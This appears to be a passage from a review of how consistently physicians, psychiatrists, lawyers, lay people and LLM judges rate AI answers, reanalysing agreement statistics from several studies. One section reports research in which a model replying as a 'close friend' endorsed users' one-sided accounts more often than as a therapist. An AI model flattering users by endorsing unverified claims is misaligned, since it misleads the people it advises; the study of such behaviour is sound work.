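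They also compare their 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 that another study found among clinicians, and call the second figure substantially higher. But 2.4% is the share of variance due to the graders, while an ICC of 0.43 means that 43% of the variance is due to the items graded. The HealthBench figure comparable to 0.43 is the shared 36%.

The small share for physicians does mean that the disagreement is not due to a few harsh graders. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians changed the overall rate by only 0.06 percentage points. After correction for multiple testing, none of 300 comparisons between medical specialties was significant. Physicians did not seem to agree more on cases within their own field, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could have missed a real effect.

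Graders disagreed more often when the prompt was missing information. Physicians had tagged the prompts for 8,526 cases in a separate consensus exercise. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where it contained no notable uncertainty, an odds ratio of 2.55. Where the prompt was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%. The odds ratio for that group, against the same baseline, is 1.01, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.25, so genuine medical uncertainty could have a modest effect in either direction.

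Missing details could plausibly split graders. If a user asks about a painkiller without mentioning age or other medication, one physician may picture a healthy adult and another a frail patient on blood thinners. When medicine has no settled answer, physicians may still agree that a good reply should say so. But the criteria also varied in this comparison, and some divide physicians more than others. Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases about seeking context and 19.2% of those about hedging. Part of the effect attributed to incomplete prompts could therefore come from the criteria used to grade the replies.

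The tags explain only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement, which Borgohain and Mariathas take as a sign that most disagreement has some other cause. That percentage makes the effect look smaller than it is. With two graders, each case is either a disagreement or an agreement, so even knowing the exact disagreement rates, 28% in one group and 13% in the other, leaves most of the variance unexplained. Prompt writers on a rating project would still do well to fill in the missing details.

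Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut the second half of the user's last message from HealthBench conversations, then asked two independent clinicians whether each of 50 AI answers responded appropriately to the missing information or gave a confident answer anyway. The clinicians agreed on 74% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.47. One approved 52% of them and the other 70%. These figures imply that they disagreed on 13 answers, and that the same clinician was stricter on 11 of them.

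A difference in strictness explains most of the disagreement in that pair, but such differences explain little of the disagreement among HealthBench's 186 physicians. A study with two or three raters can easily include one who is unusually strict or lenient. The best-known study of psychiatrists has the same problem.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. Four language models answered each one. After a 90-minute training session, three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 answers on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

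| Factor | ICC, single rater | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
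| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is below 0.40, the usual limit for "poor". Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the range only to 0.22–0.56.

Raters can have a low ICC even when their scores are close. The three psychiatrists' scores typically deviated from their average by about half a point. The mean deviation is 0.44 if two raters give an answer a 4 and the third gives it a 5, and 0.67 if they give it a 3, a 4 and a 5. Most answers scored well, and when there is so little real difference between answers, even modest disagreement produces a low ICC.

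Clinicians disagreed more on some dangerous topics. The mean deviation was 0.60 for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for answers about ADHD, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most divisive topics, although the deviation in their data was slightly higher for answers about hallucinations.

#### How much of this is strictness?

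The ICC in the table measures absolute agreement, so a constant difference in strictness between raters lowers it. The effect is largest for the boundaries factor, which covers whether an answer makes clear what an AI can and cannot do. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), while Rater A used 3, 4 and 5.

The three raters' average scores for boundaries have a variance of 0.82. The variance within a single rater's scores is much smaller, about 0.5 for Rater A and 0.2 for Rater C. Rater B's variance is not published, but if it is between 0.25 and 1, removing the constant gaps between the raters would raise the ICC from 0.087 to between 0.2 and 0.3. Differences in strictness therefore explain why boundaries has the lowest ICC of the eight factors.

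Differences in rater strictness do not explain why the other agreement scores are low. On active listening, the raters' averages are within 0.4 points of each other. Removing these differences could raise the ICC from 0.295 to at most 0.37, even if every rater used only two neighboring scores, the case where strictness matters most. For correctness, the same calculation gives an ICC of at most 0.30.

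Boundaries also has a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203. Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that when one rater scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But alpha can also be negative because some raters are consistently stricter than others. If one psychiatrist gives nearly every answer a 2 and another gives nearly every answer a 4, their scores for the same answer will usually differ by two points. Two scores picked at random will differ less on average, because both may come from the same psychiatrist, so alpha falls below zero.

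When Rater A gave a 4 for boundaries, Rater C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Rater C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, so knowing Rater A's score helps very little in predicting Rater C's.

#### Three outlooks

In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and accepted a safe answer even if it did little else. Expert B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. Expert C stressed cultural context, and gave a high boundary score only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Expert A thought it enough for an answer to recommend professional help without claiming to be therapy.

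Jafari and colleagues conclude that these outlooks are coherent, that each is defensible in psychiatric practice, and that neither more training nor discussion would reconcile them. This is plausible given the interviews, but some of the evidence is weaker than they suggest. They write that Rater C's high harm scores show that this psychiatrist saw AI answers as especially dangerous, which would fit the low scores elsewhere, but a 5 for severity in their rubric means no foreseeable harm. Rater C therefore considered the answers less harmful than the other two raters did, while being the hardest to satisfy on empathy and disclaimers.

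The rubric may also have caused some of the disagreement over boundaries. A score of 4 requires both a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A 2 is for answers that have no disclaimer and stray into diagnosis or treatment plans. An answer that recommends a therapist but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Expert A gave weight to the recommendation and Expert C to the missing statement. Separate yes-or-no questions about the statement and the recommendation would probably have produced near-unanimous answers. The psychiatrists could still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but a developer would know that this was the source of their disagreement.

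#### What would survive in pairwise comparisons

Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers, so a rater's strictness doesn't affect which answer they prefer if it is the same for both. Rater C's boundary scores would mostly produce ties, because two answers picked at random would both have a 2 about 85% of the time. Rater C would therefore rarely contradict Rater A on this factor, and would express a preference mainly when one of the answers was among the 28 that didn't score a 2.

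The remaining disagreement would carry over. If two raters' scores have a correlation of $\rho$ and roughly follow a normal distribution, they put two randomly chosen answers in the same order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

For a correlation of 0.3, about what is left once strictness is removed, that is 60%. Coin flips would give 50%.

Raters who agree on every factor can also prefer different answers if they prioritize the factors differently. Suppose one answer is warm and practical but has no disclaimer, and another is cooler but states that it comes from an AI. Going by the interviews, Expert B would pick the first and Expert C the second. It is unknown how often this would happen, because the psychiatrists never compared answers directly. Their published scores could be used to estimate it, since four answers to each of 90 messages make 540 pairs.

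The three psychiatrists all trained in the United States, and a different three could have agreed more or less. The study shows that trained specialists with a detailed rubric can disagree this much about open-ended advice, but not that they usually do. Expert B explained that a rater has to imagine who is receiving the answer, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." That observation fits the much larger HealthBench data.

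### Specialists who compare two answers

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared pairs of AI answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. The questions came from physicians at work, in a dataset called Real-POCQi. A typical question is how soon after delivery to recheck blood sugar in a patient with prediabetes. The physicians rated which answer was better on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

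Feng and colleagues report agreement between 74.1% and 76.9% on the five dimensions. They counted two ratings as agreeing if they were at most one step apart on a five-step scale, from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better". A physician who somewhat preferred A therefore counted as agreeing with one who saw no difference, so the percentages are not the share of pairs on which two physicians chose the same winner.

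Such a generous rule makes chance agreement very common. Physicians rated Gemini and Claude about equally accurate in 45% of their comparisons. If physicians chose "about equal" 44% of the time, each "somewhat better" option 20% and each "much better" option 8%, two choosing independently would land within one step of each other 70% of the time. The observed 74–77% is only slightly higher. The weighted kappas, which correct for chance, are also low, at 0.23 to 0.38 on four dimensions and 0.09 on verifiability. Two thirds of the physicians saw answers without citations, which may have left them little basis for judging which one was easier to verify.

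The agreement figures are also based on limited overlap between physicians' ratings. Each question received 1.9 ratings on average, and two ratings were comparable only if both physicians saw the same two systems in the same format.

The questions came from the platform of OpenEvidence, the company behind one of the four AI systems. The company also helped plan the data collection, emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians and paid those who responded. Its system came first on all five dimensions. None of the study's authors works for the company, and the statistician chose the analysis in advance and did not know which system was which. But only 1.2% of the physicians contacted completed the survey, and about half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts. On accuracy, account holders preferred OpenEvidence's answers by a net 34 percentage points and other physicians by 23.

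This affects the ranking of the systems more than the agreement between physicians, but it shows how much the choice of experts can matter. Feng and colleagues note that an earlier study, also based on expert ratings, reached the opposite ranking, with general-purpose models ahead of specialized tools including OpenEvidence. Its 12 physicians came from a single institution and scored answers to different questions, one answer at a time.

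### Marking against a known answer

Agreement seems much higher when physicians check an answer against a reference. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedQADE, a benchmark built from flashcards that German medical students use. Each question has one blank to fill in, such as the name of the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Ten physicians saw the reference answer and marked the answers of five language models as correct or incorrect. On the 200 questions that all ten rated, pairs of physicians agreed on an average of 84.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.61.

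The guidelines settled many borderline cases in advance. For example, if the question asks for the universal donor's blood group, "O" is wrong because it omits "negative". If the question asks which vitamin matters for clotting, the chemical name of vitamin K is right, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is too vague. Physicians could also abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge. Philipp and colleagues left those answers out of the agreement figures, which removed some of the judgments most likely to cause disagreement. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest.

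The mix of good and bad answers also affects kappa here. Physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B and 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was lower for the smaller model, at 0.62 against 0.66. Only 13.6% of the smaller model's answers were correct, which made chance agreement high.

A different scoring rule can change the agreement figure just as much. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, gathered scores that 11 physicians had given to answers from clinicians and AI models in earlier studies. They calculated how often two physicians agreed on each of five tasks.

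| Task | Scale | Difference that still counts as agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management decisions | points added up over each case | 10% of the maximum | 95% |
| Diagnosis of difficult published cases | 0 to 5 | 1 point | 92% |
| Diagnosis in an emergency department | 0 to 5 | 1 point | 88% |
| Quality of consultation notes | 0 to 10 | 10% of the maximum | 77% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, step by step | 0 to 19 | 10% of the maximum | 67% |

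On the two diagnosis tasks, a 5 means that the list of possible diagnoses contains the right one. Under the one-point rule, a physician who gives a 5 counts as agreeing with one who gives a 4, even though they differ on whether the right diagnosis is there. Agreement on management decisions reaches 95% partly because the scores for each question are added together, so if one physician is stricter on the first question and the other on the second, the differences can cancel out. Agreement is lowest on the reasoning task, where physicians award points for each candidate diagnosis and for the evidence for and against it, which gives them many small decisions to disagree on.

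Open-ended grading leaves even more to the rater's judgment. A physician grading a reply to a worried patient has to decide what the patient probably meant, which omissions matter, and whether a clear explanation makes up for a missing warning. No reference answer resolves those questions. Even on the factor called "correctness," the three psychiatrists had an ICC of only 0.204.

MedQADE shows that agreement among the same raters can depend on what they are asked to judge. Its ten physicians judged whether answers were correct and also rated each flashcard as easy, medium or hard. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.60 for correctness but 0.21 for difficulty, which was a matter of personal impression that the reference answer could not settle.

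## How do lay ratings of health answers differ from clinicians' ratings?

Lay people give high ratings to health answers that are clear, supportive and easy to act on, but their ratings are a poor guide to what clinicians think of an answer's accuracy or safety. This may be because lay raters miss things that clinicians notice, or because they notice the same things and value them differently.

Patients may rate a health answer differently from physicians because they miss a problem or because they value different qualities. A physician interviewed for *Between Knowledge and Care* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) complained that an AI answer about the diabetes drug metformin played down the need to stop taking it before a scan with contrast dye. A patient who has never heard of this rule cannot detect the problem or mark the answer down for it. If one answer explained the rule in three dense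 paragraphs and another covered it in a sentence, a physician might prefer the first because it is complete and a patient the second because it is readable, even if neither rater had missed anything.

If lay raters miss a problem, a developer can point it out to them or have a clinician check the answer. Neither step helps if lay raters and clinicians want different things from an answer.

To find out how lay and clinician ratings differ, researchers would have to show both groups the same answers and ask them the same questions, about specific content as well as overall preference. Few studies do this. Chen and colleagues instead asked 21 patients with type 2 diabetes to rate their own past use of AI tools, and seven physicians to score four models' answers to 66 questions.

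### Do lay raters miss what trained raters see?

The most direct test of detection concerns emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It replied to each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist.

The researchers checked whether replies soothed the user, reframed the situation, or endorsed the user's view of events. "They clearly don't respect you" is an endorsement because it states another person's motive as fact, based only on the user's account.

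Two raters from a university counseling program coded 60 replies. Ninety-four American adults recruited through Prolific judged the same 60 replies and 30 others, with about three people rating each reply. Both groups used a nine-item checklist, with three items for each kind of behavior. Chi and colleagues adapted the checklist for the lay raters but kept the questions nearly the same.

Lay majorities identified 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters marked (60%, confidence interval 42% to 75%). An instance is one checklist item in one reply, so a reply can contain up to three. Where both trained raters found no endorsement, lay majorities agreed 86% of the time.

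| Behavior | Marked by lay majority when present | Marked by lay majority when absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 45 points |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 47 points |
| Endorsement | 60% | 14% | 46 points |

The last column is almost the same for all three behaviors, so lay raters recognized whether each behavior was present about equally well. They were more reluctant to mark endorsement, so they missed more of it and raised fewer false alarms. Chi and colleagues instead conclude that lay people find endorsement particularly hard to identify.

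The lay raters also disagreed with one another a great deal. The ICC for a single lay rater was 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsement. The trained raters also agreed least on endorsement, with a weighted kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing.

Noise in both groups limits how closely their average scores can match, even if they are measuring the same thing. By the averaging formula given earlier, three lay raters with an individual ICC of 0.08 have a combined ICC of about 0.21. Treating the trained raters' kappa of 0.40 as an ICC, the two of them reach about 0.57. The highest correlation to expect between the two averages is then

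$$\sqrt{0.21\times0.57}\approx 0.35$$

The observed agreement between the lay and trained averages on endorsement was 0.41. All these estimates have wide margins of error, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the public as a whole sees endorsement differently from trained raters. Individual lay raters were unreliable, and three were too few for averaging to correct this. A larger panel's average score might track the trained raters' average well, but its majority vote could still miss any endorsement that fewer than half of lay people notice.

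#### Did they miss it, or not mind it?

Lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, with average ratings of 2.87 and 2.78 on a 0–4 scale. Yet across all of the nearly 9,000 replies, the friend endorsed users' interpretations more often and reframed less than the therapist did. Chi and colleagues see this as a blind spot in preference-based evaluations.

The similar averages are weak evidence for that. The friend's replies endorsed the user's interpretation only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist's did. Even if lay raters rated every such reply a full point less helpful, the averages would differ by just 0.13 points, and Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat averages less than half a point apart as equivalent.

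The trained raters did not rate helpfulness, so it is unknown whether they would have preferred the therapist. Chi and colleagues note that endorsement can be appropriate when somebody really has treated the user unfairly. A lay rater who likes such a reply may have noticed the endorsement and agreed with it. The study reports no comparison of helpfulness ratings between people who noticed endorsement and people who missed it, which would help to show whether lay raters agreed with the endorsement or did not notice it.

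### When the two groups answer different questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, March 2026) compared ratings from five licensed physicians and ten lay people. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate the same 90 answers, which three models had written to 30 posts from a medical advice forum. But the physicians rated medical qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated how easy to understand and actionable the answers were and how trustworthy they seemed.

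| Rated by | Quality | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians | Completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians | Potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people | Actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people | Trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people | Ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

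Afolabi and colleagues report that lay people rated all three models favorably. Lay ratings of the best and worst models differed by 0.15 points on trustworthiness and 0.71 points on actionability. The actionability gap is wider than the physicians' gap on accuracy, and the models come in the same order on both. The paper's claim that lay people barely separated the models therefore holds for trustworthiness but not for actionability.

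The ranking reverses for ease of understanding. Lay people found Gemini's answers the easiest to read, while physicians rated them the least complete. This may not reflect a conflict of values or even a disagreement, because the two groups rated different qualities. If asked, the physicians might also have found Gemini the easiest to read, and the lay people might have found ChatGPT the most complete.

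Lay people put more trust in ChatGPT and Gemini answers that physicians found logically consistent, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.45, but the correlation for Claude was 0.11. Trust was related to medical accuracy only for Gemini (0.47), with correlations near zero for the other two models, and was not significantly related to potential harm for any model. Lay people may detect inconsistency more easily than inaccuracy because they can notice a contradiction within an answer without outside knowledge. With only 30 answers per model, however, chance could account for much of the variation. The averaged ratings were also only moderately reliable in both groups, with ICCs of about 0.5, so even a perfect match in judgment would produce correlations of only about 0.5.

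The model that gives the most actionable answers is not always the best one overall. In Chen and colleagues' study, physicians gave ERNIE Bot the highest score of four models for practical guidance, 17.1 out of 20, but ranked it third overall. They found its step-by-step instructions easy to follow but said the instructions sometimes left out safety conditions, such as warnings for patients with eye or nerve damage. A lay rater who rewards clear steps could easily prefer such an answer.

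#### An earlier study of patient messages

In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared lay satisfaction with clinicians' judgments of quality. They took 59 patient messages and the clinicians' original replies from electronic health records, and had AI systems write replies to the same messages. Six clinicians rated the replies for information quality and empathy. Thirty lay people, none of whom had written the messages, instead rated their satisfaction with the clinicians' replies and with those of the AI system that the clinicians had scored highest.

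Average satisfaction was 3.96 out of 5 for the AI replies and 3.05 for the clinicians' replies. Kim and colleagues concluded that satisfaction does not necessarily match quality, because satisfaction with the AI replies was highest in cardiology while clinicians gave their highest quality ratings in endocrinology. The evidence for that mismatch is weak, because satisfaction was 4.09 in cardiology and 4.00 in endocrinology, and the difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure. The article does not give the clinicians' quality scores.

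The preference for AI replies over clinicians' replies is much clearer, but length may explain part of it. The AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and the clinicians' 254. Lay raters were more satisfied with the clinicians' longer replies than with their shorter ones. A doctor who knows the patient can sometimes answer in two sentences, which may seem curt to someone who doesn't know the history.

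### Patients prefer rewritten answers, but do physicians?

In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (April 2026), Barone, Di Serio and colleagues tested whether language models can improve answers written by medical professionals. They reported ratings of the original answers, of answers that models wrote themselves, and of originals that models had rewritten in plainer language. Physicians rated the answers for clinical accuracy, style and linguistic precision, while patients rated the same types of answer for trust, comprehensibility and emotional tone.

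Half of the material came from US National Institutes of Health (NIH) websites. On a scale from 1 to 5, patients rated these texts 2.1 for comprehensibility and 2.5 for trust, and they rated the rewritten versions between 4.4 and 4.7 on both. The other half came from an online consultation service where doctors write directly to patients. Patients already rated those answers about 4.6 to 4.7, so rewriting could add little. Plain language probably explains most of the gain on the NIH texts, since the models were told to keep the meaning identical.

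The physicians' ratings are harder to interpret. Original answers have a perfect 5.00 for accuracy, style and precision in both datasets, with no variation. Barone and colleagues do not say they fixed these scores in advance, but their expert rating form has a space only for a "model-generated answer", and they describe physicians as the reference for medical quality. The perfect scores may therefore have been assumed rather than measured. Their conclusion that no model surpassed the physicians would hold either way, because 5 is the top of the scale.

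Very few physicians seem to have taken part. Most of the standard deviations are what two ratings would produce. For example, GPT-5's rewrites of the consultation answers have an average accuracy of 3.00 and a standard deviation of 2.83, which is what a 1 and a 5 would give. Three other models' rewrites have the same average and standard deviation. If there were two physicians, one rated these rewrites fully accurate and the other rated them completely inaccurate. One entry in the same table, an average of 4.00 with a standard deviation of 2.83, is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5.

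With that caution, one contrast in the consultation data does suggest that patients missed errors. Physicians rated Claude's ordinary answers 5.00 for accuracy, and patients rated them 4.65 for trust. When the researchers asked Claude for short sentences and common words, the accuracy rating fell to 1.50, but the trust rating rose slightly to 4.75. If the physicians were right, patients trusted the less accurate answers at least as much. A larger panel of physicians would need to confirm this.

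### Are LLM judges closer to lay people or to specialists?

Only one of these studies, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), asked both groups for an overall preference between the same answers. The researchers wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. For each subject, ten experts (registered dietitians or clinical psychologists), ten lay people and an LLM judge, GPT-4, chose the better answer overall.

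| Agreement on the better answer | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |

Szymanski and colleagues report that the difference between lay people and specialists is highly significant. But all the percentages for GPT-4 are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each one compares GPT-4's choices with a group's overall choice on 25 pairs. If so, the difference is four pairs in diet and five in mental health. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with specialists by four percentage points in each field, which would be one pair.

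The main text does not report how often lay people and specialists agreed with each other, but the possible range can be worked out from how often each group differed from GPT-4. GPT-4 differed from lay people on 5 diet pairs and from dietitians on 9. Each pair has only two possible winners, so lay people and dietitians chose opposite answers on at least 4 pairs (if all 5 were among the 9) and at most 14 (if none were). The same reasoning gives between 5 and 15 pairs for lay people and psychologists. Winner reversals therefore occurred on at least 16% of the diet pairs and 20% of the mental health pairs, compared with 9.2% of the unanimous pairs in MultiPref. As in MultiPref, some of these could be close pairs on which a different ten specialists would also have chosen differently.

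In Szymanski and colleagues' study, specialists explained their preferences by pointing both to errors and to what would help the reader. One dietitian rejected an answer for a misleading claim about carbohydrates, an error that lay readers could miss. A psychologist preferred a short list of symptoms because the person asking might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and more detail could increase their worry. Another psychologist favored a more thorough answer to a different question. The researchers did not analyze lay people's reasons, so the study can't show whether missed errors or different judgments about what helps the reader were the more common source of disagreement.

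Later evidence on LLM judges is mixed. Jha (2026) also found them somewhat closer to crowdworkers than to experts in general chat. But Chi and colleagues' two judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, were closer to the trained raters. Their weighted kappas were 0.63 to 0.72 with the trained raters' average and 0.30 to 0.42 with the lay average. Noise explains some of that gap, because the lay averages were much less reliable.

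The task may also matter, because GPT-4 judged which answer was better overall, while the newer judges used a detailed checklist of behaviors with examples. A model could apply a clinical checklist much as a trained rater does and still choose the same answers as lay people when asked which is better overall. The newer judges are also two years more advanced, so a fair test would give the same model both tasks on the same answers.

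## Do lawyers agree with one another, and do lay people agree with lawyers?

How well lawyers agree depends on what they are judging. They rank exam answers in a similar order, but two law graduates who chose the more persuasive of two arguments agreed little more often than chance. Lay readers of privacy policies usually give the same answers as legally trained readers when the members of each group largely agree among themselves, though on many questions one or both groups are divided. Nobody knows how often lawyers and lay people prefer different AI answers to legal questions, because there appears to be no public dataset in which both groups compare the same pairs of answers.

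### Lawyers on four tasks

#### Grading exam answers

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Each open question comes with a professor's reference answer. Three lawyers with Swiss master's degrees and completed or ongoing doctorates scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 and a weighted kappa of 0.49, and two lawyers' scores for the same answer differed by 1.95 points on average.

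The gap between 0.70 and 0.49 suggests that some of the experts were stricter than others. A correlation ignores constant strictness, while weighted kappa counts it as disagreement. If two experts spread their scores equally widely, the two measures are related by

$$\kappa_w \approx \frac{r}{1+\dfrac{d^2}{2s^2}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation, $d$ is the difference between the experts' average scores and $s$ is the standard deviation of each expert's scores. To turn 0.70 into 0.49, $d$ has to be about 0.9 standard deviations. Pairwise comparisons would remove that strictness, and by the formula used earlier for the psychiatrists, a correlation of 0.70 means that two experts would put two randomly chosen answers in the same order about 75% of the time. Those answers would usually be to different exam questions, though, and two answers to the same question may be closer in quality.

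#### Rating compliance with the EU AI Act

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, such as credit scoring tools. A team of six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers rated how likely each system was to comply with one article of the EU AI Act, from 1 to 5. Three of them rated each excerpt, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651.

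Two raters with opposite biases caused much of the disagreement. One scored 0.917 points too low on average and the other 0.600 points too high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786, but Marino and colleagues kept their ratings to avoid excluding people after seeing the results. Such biases matter in a compliance assessment because it applies a fixed threshold. One credit scoring excerpt received a 1 and two 5s.

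#### Preserving legal meaning

In *JUDGEBERT*, Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 simplify 297 passages from Canadian insurance forms. Five law students rated from 1 to 10 how well each simplification kept the legal meaning. A single word can change that meaning. In Quebec law, a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile, so swapping "vehicle" and "automobile" could change what a policy covers.

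The students gave the same score only 26% of the time, and alpha was 0.10. The scoring procedure probably lowered agreement. Students first decided whether a text was accurate (7 to 10), imprecise (2 to 6) or completely wrong (1), then took off a point for each error, starting from the top of the chosen range. Two students who found the same single error but chose different ranges could therefore score a text 9 and 5. Two of the five students were also stricter and gave a 1 more often. Nobody saw the full contract, so the students may have imagined different contexts for the same clause.

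#### Choosing the more persuasive argument

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used the method closest to the way people label preference pairs. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides of 15 appeal cases on which the judges had split. Two law graduates then read pairs of arguments for the same side of a case and picked the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge.

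The graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, with a kappa of 0.116. Two people choosing at random would agree on 90 pairs on average, and on 100 or more about 8% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the graduates shared any standard. The task was hard by design, because the cases had no clear answer, both arguments reached the same conclusion, and the graduates had to predict somebody else's reaction.

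The two graduates did agree on which model wrote the best arguments. One preferred GPT-5.1 in 66% of its comparisons and the other in 59%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second in one graduate's ranking and last in the other's. MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers, by contrast, produced identical rankings.

### Why a correlation, an alpha and a percentage cannot be ranked

| Study | Task | Raters per item | Raw agreement | Other measures |
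|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Score an exam answer, 0–10 | 3 | not reported | correlation 0.70, weighted kappa 0.49 |
| Marino and colleagues | Rate compliance, 1–5 | 3 | not reported | alpha 0.651 |
| Beauchemin and colleagues | Rate legal meaning, 1–10 | 5 | 26% | alpha 0.10 |
| Suttle and Lillis | Choose one of two arguments | 2 | 56% | kappa 0.116 |

The graduates who compared arguments and the students who rated legal meaning had almost the same chance-corrected agreement. The graduates' raw agreement was more than twice as high, but they had two options rather than ten, which produces far more agreement by chance.

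Two other tasks done by the law students in Quebec show the same effect. The students chose from four options to judge whether a text had become simpler, and agreed on 57% of judgments, with an alpha of 0.18. They chose from 18 options to judge what kind of clause it was, and agreed on 60%, with an alpha of 0.55. If alpha treated every mismatch equally, chance agreement would have been 48% on simplicity and 12% on the kind of clause.

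Alpha also depends on how much the items differ. Marino and colleagues instructed their model to write about a third of the excerpts as compliant and the rest as non-compliant, so the scores cover the whole scale and have a variance of about 2.2. If their alpha is based on squared differences, the variance between raters of the same excerpt is about 0.76. If the excerpts had been similar enough to reduce the total variance to 1, the same disagreements would have given an alpha of 0.24.

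A correlation can be high even if two raters never give the same score. Suttle and Lillis had two research assistants count the separate points in 50 AI-written arguments, and the two counts matched for only one argument. One assistant used a broader definition of a point and consistently counted fewer. If one assistant had always counted half as many points as the other, their correlation would have been perfect.

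Doctoral-level lawyers graded the exams, while students rated legal meaning, so the better agreement on exams could come from the graders' training, the task or the reference answers. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give the same lawyers several of the tasks and report the same measures for each.

### What do lawyers disagree about when they read the same facts?

Lawyers can disagree about a case before they reach any question of law, because they consider different facts important. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, gave two specialists in human rights law the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each right the applicant said a state had violated, the lawyers predicted the court's decision and highlighted the text that supported their prediction.

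Across 76 combinations of case and right, the average kappa for individual words was 0.24. The average case description had 2,764 words, of which one lawyer highlighted 485 and the other 373. With highlights of that length, a kappa of 0.24 means both lawyers highlighted only about 150 of the same words. Raw agreement would still be about 80%, because both lawyers left most of the text unmarked.

One lawyer's highlights were longer than the other's, but this explains little of their disagreement. If the longer highlights had contained everything the other lawyer marked, kappa would have been about 0.85.

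Xu and colleagues found that lower agreement was most clearly associated with complaints that the court's database had left out, usually because they were secondary to the main one. Kappa was 0.09 for these complaints and 0.28 for the others. Kappa was also lower for complaints about the right to a fair trial (0.15) than for other complaints (0.26). This right has many parts, and the lawyers said they needed to know which one the applicant was relying on. Agreement also tended to be lower when the account of the facts was longer.

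The researchers conclude that the disagreement came mainly from missing information about the complaints. This fits the HealthBench data, in which physicians disagreed more often when a prompt lacked context. But secondary complaints may also be harder because the case file contains less information about them. If so, a fuller description of the complaint would help only partly.

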